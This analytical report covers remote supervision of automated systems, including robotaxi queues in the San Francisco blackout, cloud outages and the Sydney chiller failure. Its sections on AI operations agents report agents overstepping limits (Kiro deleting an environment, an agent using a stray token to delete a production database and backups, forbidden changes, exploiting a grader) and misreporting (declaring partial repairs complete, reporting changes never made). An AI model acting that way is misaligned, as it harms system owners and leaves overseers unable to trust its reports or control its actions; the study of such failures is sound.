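Here *N* is the number of machines, *r* is how many requests each machine makes per hour, and *s* is how long a request takes, in hours. Suppose 1,000 machines each send one request every 10 hours, and each request takes 3 minutes. Together they make 100 requests an hour, which take 300 minutes, or 5 hours, of attention, so *a* is 5.

Five supervisors would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and supervisors' idle time in a quiet spell cannot be used in a busy one. The table below estimates the delays in the example using the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that the time each takes to handle varies randomly around an average of 3 minutes. The last column instead covers the case where one event makes all 1,000 machines ask for help at once.

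| Supervisors on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear 1,000 requests made at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 1 min 46 s | 8 h 20 min |
| 8 | 17% | 10 s | 6 h 15 min |
| 10 | 4% | about 1 s | 5 h |
| 100 | almost none | almost none | 30 min |

On ordinary days, ten supervisors are busy half the time and respond to nearly every machine immediately, so a manager judging by those days would see no reason to hire an eleventh. When all the machines need help at the same time, the requests add up to 3,000 minutes of work, which takes ten people five hours. The average machine waits about two and a half hours.

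The formula for ordinary days fails here because it assumes that machines get into difficulty independently. Machines that run the same software and meet the same problem will all request help at the same time. Clearing the queue in ten minutes would take 300 people, and hiring that many would remove most of the saving. An operator can also give the machines a fallback for when no one answers, answer the most urgent requests first, or take machines out of service as the queue grows. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. That limits new requests, but the cars already waiting on the road still need help.

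### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event closely resembles the worked example.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

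At a public conference in January 2026, the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, asked Waymo how many of its cars had stalled. Waymo's representative declined to say, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The commission then asked in writing, and Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended when the car drove on, and staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. It also reports, in its account of a later city hearing, that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and the fleet had only about 1,000 cars, so some must have stopped more than once.

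In the example, a machine leaves the queue for good once it has an answer. The real event was worse in this respect, because a robotaxi that had crossed one dark junction could reach another a few streets later and request help again.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, if each of the 1,593 long stops had needed 3 minutes of an agent's time, the total would have been about 80 hours of work, or a little over an hour for 70 agents with nothing else to do. If all 7,000 crossings had needed 3 minutes, the same agents would have been busy for five hours. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds, which would have made the queue far shorter. So either requests took much longer than usual in the blackout, or there were very many of them, or far fewer than 70 agents were free to answer. Waymo has not published enough to tell which. At the hearing in March 2026, it also declined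 to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for the size of its fleet.

Axios noted that the power cut also disrupted cellular service, which may have contributed to the problem by preventing cars from sending their questions to remote agents. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order, and a system that handles each car's request separately is badly suited to that.

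When a driverless car cannot tell how to proceed, stopping is usually safe, but that depends on where it stops. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later, nearly two hours after its press office had said that the cars were still running. It had the cars pull over and sent them back to its depots in waves.

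The event that stopped the cars also delayed emergency services trying to reach a human supervisor. Dispatchers on the city's 911 line called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. San Francisco also complained of long waits in its filing to the commission. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

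### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main technical change was an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update reduces *r*, the number of requests per car, when it would otherwise jump, but cars now cross some junctions without a check that Waymo once thought prudent. Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for dealing with the most serious problems first. It did not say when it would have more capacity to respond. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relies too much on police and firefighters to move its cars.

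The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, has since adopted stricter rules. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles by sending the companies an electronic boundary. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that a company must direct its fleet out of such an area within two minutes and give first responders a way to manually override a vehicle. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026), the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Some of the new rules carry out an earlier state law, so the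 blackout was not the only reason for them.

The 30-second rule covers the hotline but sets no time limit for answering the cars, which was where the backlog began. The two-minute rule works only if the company can still reach its vehicles, and a disaster that damages the mobile network could prevent that. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that two specialists had asked for stronger requirements in the days after the blackout. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

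Waymo's fleet has kept growing, with some setbacks. The June recall followed reports of cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. In November the company paused freeway driving throughout the United States after California banned it (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

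Sometimes a remotely supervised machine can be moved only by a person on site. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo's remote agents could not have driven it away because the company does not let them drive. A car on a city street has people nearby who can drive, but the nearest person able to free a stuck robot at an unstaffed data centre may be a technician on call some distance away.

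## Software and AI agents that change and repair computing systems

A robot stuck between two racks needs someone nearby to free it, but engineers can repair the software on those racks from anywhere. Programs now correct many software faults before an engineer learns of them.

### How a cloud keeps itself running

A cloud company rents out computing power over the internet, from data centres with far more machines than people could set up by hand. Its engineers therefore write down the desired state of the system, for instance that 50 copies of a shop's payment program should be running. Automatic programs called controllers compare that description with what is actually running and correct any difference. If a server running four of the copies breaks, the controller finds only 46 and starts four more elsewhere. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, works this way. A cooling controller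 does much the same when it holds a setpoint.

A controller enforces the description even if it is wrong. If an engineer types 5 instead of 50 for the number of copies, the controller shuts down 45 working copies. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

Problems that the controllers cannot fix go to an on-call engineer, who receives a stream of alerts, many of them redundant. The engineer has to work out whether anything is wrong, which symptoms share a cause and what changed recently. The engineer may then roll back (return to the previous version), change a setting or write new code, before checking that the service has recovered.

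### Where AI agents come in

AI agents can now do some of the work of changing and repairing computing systems. To diagnose a fault, an agent reads the alerts, logs and recent changes and suggests a cause. To repair it, an agent restarts programs, rolls back a release or edits a setting. During deployment, when new code is tested and put into service, agents also write a patch if a test fails. Tian and colleagues list operations agents from Amazon, Microsoft and Resolve AI. At OpenAI, agents handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

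An agent's power depends on what it may change. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, distinguish two kinds of authority in deployment. Data-plane authority lets an agent patch a program or rerun a test, while control-plane authority lets it change the rules of the process, such as who must approve a release or how many errors trigger a rollback. An agent with control-plane authority could remove the checks on its own later work.

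Barnes and colleagues found no publicly documented system that let an agent change those rules without human approval. They worry that the boundary could shift through small extensions, each reasonable by itself. For example, an agent that writes patches could later gain the right to edit the workflow that tests them. Their evidence comes partly from vendors' documentation, which describes how a product is meant to work, but customers and the vendors' own engineers may set it up differently.

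### The AWS failure of October 2025

Automation can fail on a large scale without any AI model. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted about 14 and a half hours. It disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two programs act in an unlucky order, and mentions no AI model.

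The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numeric addresses of machines. In this case the machines are load balancers, which share incoming requests among servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and the addresses change often as AWS adds capacity and works around broken hardware, so AWS automated the updates.

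A program called the DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Other programs, called DNS Enactors, applied the plans. AWS ran three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that the others could carry on if one failed. An Enactor checked once that a plan was newer than the one in force, and then applied it to the addresses one at a time.

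AWS did not publish the plans' numbers, but with invented ones the sequence was as follows:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force and begins. Unusual delays hold it up at several addresses, and it keeps retrying.
2. The Planner goes on writing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 120 and quickly applies it everywhere, including to DynamoDB's main address for the region.
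3. Enactor A reaches the main address and overwrites plan 120 with plan 100. Its only check took place long before, when plan 100 really was the newer one.
4. Enactor B, having finished, runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. It deletes plan 100, which is now live.
5. Every numeric address for DynamoDB's main name disappears with the plan.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no program that used that name could make a new connection to DynamoDB in the region. Normally the Planner's next plan would have restored the addresses, but the deletion of the active plan had left the system's records inconsistent, and no Enactor could apply another plan in that condition. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but not against a fault in the records they shared. The outage was a common-cause failure that redundancy made possible, because the race between Enactors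 could not have happened with only one.

Engineers identified the DNS fault at 12:38 a.m. Some of their repair tools depended on DynamoDB, so they had to get those tools working before they could make much more progress. They had restored the records by hand by 2:25 a.m.

The failure had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program holds a temporary lease on each physical server, which it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all at once. Attempts timed out before finishing and went back in the queue.

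A queue like this can stop moving. Suppose the program renews 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. It can clear a queue of 6,000 attempts in time. If 100,000 servers need leases, the last would wait nearly 17 minutes, so almost every attempt would expire before its turn and rejoin the queue, keeping the program fully busy without making progress. San Francisco's robotaxis had a similar problem two months later, when cars kept rejoining a queue.

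AWS had no recovery procedure for this. After trying several measures, engineers began at 4:14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease, but then the program that gives new virtual servers their network settings fell behind. Some new load-balancing machines went into service before their settings arrived and failed their health checks. The automation kept removing working machines and putting them back until engineers switched off part of it at 9:36 a.m. Customers trying to report problems had also been locked out of the support site for almost three hours. The site had moved to another region as planned and could keep working if the account system stopped responding, but the account system was returning wrong data instead.

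At almost every stage, the engineers recovered by slowing the automation down or turning it off. To do this, they had to know which program to stop and what else relied on it. Technicians inside the data centres could have done little, because the physical servers were working. Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault, which implies that it had another way to maintain the records. Some operators of critical infrastructure could not switch off their automation for weeks.

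### The Kiro incident

A much smaller AWS failure, in December 2025, did involve an AI agent. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make some changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system's whole set of programs and settings. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

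Amazon disputed this in a public statement, attributing the incident to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and reported no customer inquiries about it. A cost-tracking tool could be down for 13 hours in one region without many people noticing, so the two accounts of the incident's size differ less than they seem to.

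The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It later issued a statement calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies can be true if something went wrong in an internal system.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so reports of it rest on anonymous sources. Amazon did say that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If the sources are right, either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

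### Permissions inherited from a person

The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of who was to blame, but they described much the same arrangement. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In both accounts, an agent working in an engineer's name could do whatever that engineer could, including things that neither needed to do. A permission check based only on the engineer's role does not distinguish between a person and a program using that role.

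Amazon's argument is sound but incomplete. A role with fewer permissions would have prevented anyone from deleting the environment, by hand or with an agent. People also make such mistakes. In 2017 the software company GitLab deleted the database of its own production system, the live system that customers use. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production.

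The argument leaves out how often engineers and agents would each use a dangerous permission. Engineers with broad permissions use only a few of them, and know roughly what a live system looks like and what would happen if they deleted it. This is partly why companies have been able to tolerate carelessly defined roles. An agent may consider any command that works, and it may issue hundreds in an hour. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but its public statement gives no figures. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. If the tools led to more changes, there could be more errors even at the same error rate per change.

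Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how agents behave when nobody has told them exactly what to change. They wrote 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a test system, and worded each one 32 ways, varying how clearly they named the action and the target. The agents ran without asking for confirmation. Whenever an agent acted, the researchers compared the system before and after.

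When they acted, the agents touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When the target was named precisely, 67.9% of actions were correct and confined to the task, compared with 8.6% under the vaguest wording. Agents usually picked a plausible target and went ahead. They acted almost as often when the wording put the operation on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs), as when it did not (65.5%).

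That matters for inherited permissions, because an engineer who realises that a system is live would normally slow down. Ji and colleagues also found more overreach on shared systems. Agents went beyond the task in 60% of runs involving deployment and traffic, and in 77% of those involving infrastructure and monitoring. The models were small or cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the best current agents.

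An agent can also gain permissions that nobody meant to give it. In 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch and deleted the company's production database and all its backups. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway, the hosting company, gave every token full permissions. Railway later recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

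A list of the permissions a company has deliberately granted may understate what an agent can reach. If an agent works under an engineer's account, investigators may be unable to tell from the log which of them issued a command, and "user error" becomes hard to confirm or refute. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that every agent should have its own account, as few permissions as possible and its own record of actions.

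After the Kiro incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. This returns production changes to step two of automation, in which the system acts only after approval. Review works only if reviewers check what they approve, but limits on the agent's own permissions would apply even if they approved changes without checking them.

Limiting an AI agent's permissions would not have prevented one of the outages at Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, because an engineer made the change using their own permissions. The site had four serious incidents in a week. One blocked checkout, prices and accounts for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice. The agent had taken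 that advice from an old wiki, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Amazon then moved to make senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

### How often operations agents succeed

Researchers test operations agents by deliberately breaking a working system and asking the agent to repair it. The results depend heavily on how the researchers define a successful repair.

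| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* (2026) | 90 problems on live systems, usually one at a time | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% repaired |
| Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena* | 20 repairs that must last and must not touch anything else | 64.3% repaired |
| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 2.4% repaired in time |

Agents repaired more problems than they correctly diagnosed on *SREGym*, because restarting a program or undoing the latest change can work without an explanation. *SREGym* counts a repair once the fault has gone and the system is healthy. Fu and colleagues also checked that the service stayed healthy under traffic, that the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and that the agent had changed only what the task allowed. They tested ten combinations of model and software, including GPT-6 Astra and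 Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 trials of up to an hour each. The best, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, had a success rate of 64.3%, compared with about 35% across all trials.

Many of the failures happened after the agent had found the answer. In 672 trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution and still failed. In about half of these, the repair was correct but the service had not recovered when the agent declared the job done, often because of a backlog or damaged records. Most of the others failed a safety check because the agent kept making changes, such as raising a connection limit too high after setting it correctly. For eight of the models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

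In 448 of the 1,948 failures (23%), the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. The agents had much less access than an engineer would have, but it still allowed them to make these changes. In an earlier version of the tasks, one agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the machine that did the grading.

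Tian and colleagues tested agents on continuous work. Each agent looked after a small online service for 90 minutes while faults arrived faster and faster, with about six active at a time. Every two minutes it received the alert history and could act. For each fault, it earned a third of a point for linking the alerts to an incident, another third for then finding the cause and the last third for a repair. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it from the first two stages. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5.

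The low repair rate partly reflects a harsh test. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it, and the agents ran on cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. There was also no human team for comparison. One agent that scored 25.4 on the full schedule with Kimi K2.5 scored 38.9 when only five faults arrived, though other conditions also differed. As the load grew, that agent's incident reports rose from about 4 to 36 every two minutes while it made few changes to the system, which is more troubling for a remote operations centre than the low repair rate. With some agents, users also had worse service than if nobody had intervened.

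Few of these tests include human participants, so it is hard to say how far agents fall short of the engineers they might replace. In one that does, cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks from its daily work without human help. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computing jobs that produce AI models. The rate was 35% for launching the runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. For building research infrastructure it was 43%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

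The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Task selection also affects the comparison between kinds of work, since researchers may delegate easy monitoring tasks and hard programming tasks. Still, the gap between monitoring systems and changing them matches the caution of data-centre operators in the 2026 Uptime survey, who were far more willing to let AI analyse data than change equipment.

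If a remote operations centre gave the best agent 100 incidents like those in Fu and colleagues' tests, about 36 would remain unsolved. Roughly a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's failures involved a forbidden change, so in about four of those 36 cases staff would also have to find and undo the change. They could not rely on the agent's reports to identify the forbidden changes or the unsolved incidents. On the tasks with several faults, agents of all kinds made only part of the repair in 595 trials, and in 549 of those they declared the work complete.

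## What a small staff can do when automation fails

Engineers in another country can finish a repair that an AI agent left half done, as long as the machines still have power and cooling. If the cooling stops, someone may have to go to the roof and restart it. In Sydney in August 2023, Microsoft's staff did not reach the roof in time. The company's published reviews describe that night in unusual detail.

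### The Sydney outage

At 08:41 UTC on 30 August, early evening in Sydney, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centres, and the voltage on the utility line dipped. Such a voltage sag can trip large motors even if it lasts less than a second. Chillers in several buildings shut down at once. Some restarted automatically, but 13 of about 20 did not, according to Microsoft's final review, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels*.

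The staff went up to the roofs and restarted those chillers one building after another. The last five on their route cooled two adjacent data halls. By the time the staff reached them, the water in the pipes was so hot that a built-in protective lock blocked the restart. The two halls needed at least four working chillers. Before the dip they had five running and two in reserve, but all five tripped and only one of the reserves started, as iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports, citing Microsoft's preliminary review.

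The times below up to 11:34 come from the preliminary review, as reproduced in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours*. Later times come from the final review.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the dip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | 0 | The voltage dips |
| 08:43 | 2 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 10:30 | 109 | Monitoring software reports failures in storage and databases |
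| 11:15 | 154 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | 173 | Staff start shutting down the two halls |
| 12:12 | 211 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | 289 | The halls are back to normal temperatures |
| 15:10 | 389 | All the equipment has power again |

Some of the computers had already switched themselves off in the heat, and the staff shut down the rest remotely. Microsoft said thermal warnings had directed the shutdown "by design", according to Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*. Nearly three hours of work on the chillers had failed to get them running, but once the computers stopped producing heat, the water cooled and the chillers were running within 38 minutes.

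By then the heat had damaged some of the storage hardware. The diagnostic software could not examine machines that were off, so technicians in Sydney had to remove and reseat components one by one to find the faulty ones. They had to put some faulty parts back temporarily to recover the data. Reseating components is one of the jobs that Meta is trying to give to robots.

The recovery software slowed the recovery by marking healthy machines as faulty and approving out-of-date requests, much as an out-of-date plan later broke DynamoDB at AWS. A group of Microsoft servers holding more than 250,000 databases then failed. Microsoft had no well-tested tool for moving databases out of a group in that condition, so engineers had to move each one with a script. Most services were back by 22:40 UTC that day, but Microsoft dates the full recovery to 3 September.

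The customers included Bank of Queensland, the airline Jetstar and the operator of Australia's electricity market. Global-Roam, which supplies software for that market, told its own customers at 9:52 p.m. Sydney time that it could do little except wait for Microsoft. Its timeline, *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), records an email from the market operator at 10:35 p.m. declaring a major incident for the operator's applications in the region.

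### How much of it was a staffing failure

Microsoft's preliminary review called the night staffing "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner", and the company temporarily raised the team from three to seven. News reports focused on the figure of three. Microsoft corrected this in its final review, saying that three people could reset chillers but other operations staff were also on site. It concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers carrying the most heat.

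The published times make that plausible. The team restarted eight chillers before it reached the last five, no later than 11:15. That took at most 152 minutes, an average of 19 minutes or less per chiller, including the walks between buildings. The two halls had one working chiller and needed three more. At that rate, the team would have needed no more than about an hour if it had gone there first, and the storage alarms came after 109 minutes. The estimate is not conclusive, because the water may have passed the restart limit before the hour was up.

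The chillers should already have restarted by themselves, but according to the preliminary review their pumps never received the signal to run. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data-centre operations in the Asia-Pacific region, said that nobody should have had to intervene, and that "you never want to deploy humans to fix problems" that software can fix. Microsoft has since changed the chiller management software, and the restart procedure now puts the hottest halls first.

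If the automatic restart had worked that night, neither the route nor the number of people would have mattered. With a better route, three people would probably have been enough. Four more people on the old route would have helped only if the group had split up, since seven people walking together reach the last roof no sooner than three. The site was short of staff, but this mattered because the automatic restart had already failed and the route was poor.

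On 7 February 2023 a power surge had tripped every chiller in one of Microsoft's data centres in Southeast Asia, and staff switched off four storage units to protect them, according to IsDown's *Outage in Azure* (2023), a copy of Microsoft's status notice. Microsoft therefore already knew that it could lose many chillers at once, yet it admitted that its Sydney procedure was slow for an event of that size. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told DatacenterDynamics that in a similar incident he was involved in, the water became too hot for the chillers to restart after a power problem.

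John Booth, a data-centre consultant, blamed a basic design flaw and thought the backup generators should have kept the cooling going. But generators take several seconds to start, so they would have started too late to cover a very brief dip. Booth also said that three people is normal for a night shift, and that data centres often rely on contractors who promise to respond within four hours. A contractor called at 08:43 could have met that promise and still arrived more than an hour after the halls shut down.

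### How to work out the time available

Computers go on producing heat after the chillers stop, and the chilled water already in the pipes and tanks absorbs it for a while. The Uptime Institute (2023) says that operators can tolerate cooling failures "for minutes rather than seconds". The number of minutes depends mainly on the amount of water and the heat going into it:

> *t* = (*V* × *c* × Δ*T*) / *P*

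*V* is the volume of water in cubic metres, and Δ*T* is how many degrees Celsius the water can warm before something goes wrong. *P* is the heat in megawatts, or megajoules per second. *c* is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4.19 megajoules.

If a hall has 100 cubic metres of chilled water that can safely warm by 10 degrees, the water can absorb 100 × 4.19 × 10, or 4,190 megajoules. That would last 4,190 seconds, about 70 minutes, in a hall producing 1 megawatt of heat, and about 7 minutes in one producing 10 megawatts.

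The staff's side of the comparison is a second sum:

> *T* = *d* + *m* × (*n* / *k*)

Restarting all the chillers takes *d* + *m* × (*n* / *k*) minutes, with *n* / *k* rounded up. Here *d* is the number of minutes it takes to notice the fault and reach the first chiller, *m* is the minutes per restart, *n* is the number of chillers to restart and *k* is the number of teams working separately. If four chillers need restarting, each takes 10 minutes and the first team arrives after 10 minutes, one team needs 50 minutes, two need 30 and four need 20.

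| Heat from the hall | Time available | One team (50 min) | Two teams (30 min) | Four teams (20 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 70 min | In time | In time | In time |
| 2 MW | 35 min | Too late | In time | In time |
| 3 MW | 23 min | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 5 MW | 14 min | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 10 MW | 7 min | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In this example, extra people change the outcome only between about 1.4 and 3.5 megawatts. One team is enough below that range, and even four teams are too slow above it. At 10 megawatts, the water's margin is used up before anyone starts work on a chiller.

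The first formula is a simplification that assumes the pumps keep running and all the water shares the heat. Air, metal and concrete also absorb some heat, which adds time. Any chiller that is still working adds time too, because *P* is only the heat that is not being removed. The Sydney halls needed four chillers, so one working chiller could have removed a quarter of the full heat load, making the same water last a third longer.

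When choosing Δ*T*, engineers usually have in mind the temperature at which computers fail, but in Sydney the restart lock on the chillers mattered more. Once the water passes the lock's temperature limit, staff cannot restart the chillers until something cools the water, however many people are on the roof. Operators should therefore base Δ*T* on whichever limit comes first.

Staff in a remote operations centre cannot restart a locked chiller, but they can reduce *P*. If they switch off nine-tenths of the computers in the 10-megawatt hall as soon as the chillers trip, the 7 minutes become 70, which gives a single team time to work. This guarantees an outage to avoid a probable, longer one, so somebody on duty needs the authority to do it without asking permission. The decision is also much easier with a number agreed in advance. ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off*, an article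 for cooling engineers, notes that nobody wants to do this calculation five minutes before the chiller stops.

The margins are shrinking as computers become denser. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, reports in *Integrated Design Principles* that power per AI rack is rising from about 120 kilowatts to several hundred, with megawatt racks expected soon. Many of these racks use liquid cooling, which can shorten how long equipment survives a power failure and let one fault affect several machines, according to the Uptime Institute (2025). Suppose the loop serving one 120-kilowatt rack holds 200 litres and has the same 10-degree margin. If the pump linking it to the main system stops, the margin lasts 70 seconds, or 14 seconds if the rack draws 600 kilowatts. Only automatic equipment can respond that fast, so the number of people on site doesn't affect whether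 the rack stays on after this kind of fault.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the fault quickly, which is hard when the automation nearly always works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the operator of an automated plant is left with monitoring the automation and taking over or calling for help if it goes wrong. People are bad at monitoring, and the automation makes them worse at responding when it fails.

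Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring came from experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for something rare. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in even steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour. The Morning Paper's *Ironies of automation* (2020), a computer scientist's summary, quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, which is a small fraction of a night shift.

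The usual solution is software that monitors the plant and raises an alarm. This works for any fault that somebody foresaw and wrote an alarm for. But a person then has to notice when the alarm system is wrong or silent, which happens even less often than a fault in the plant. At Joo and Kim's test plant in South Korea, an AI agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. A supervisor who relied on the agent's messages would have received no alarm.

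Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without checking it. It can lead a person to miss a fault because the system did not flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation. Participants in flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s made both errors, even when their other instruments were correct.

Careful people also approve changes without checking them. Suppose an AI system prepares 100 changes a day for approval, 99 of them are sound, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than a normal shift, and finds one bad change. A supervisor who approves everything unread will be right 99 times in 100, and on most days the bad change may do no visible harm, so the supervisor will see no evidence that the checks were worth doing. If the supervisor is also answering requests from a queue of other machines,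 the checks are the easiest thing to drop.

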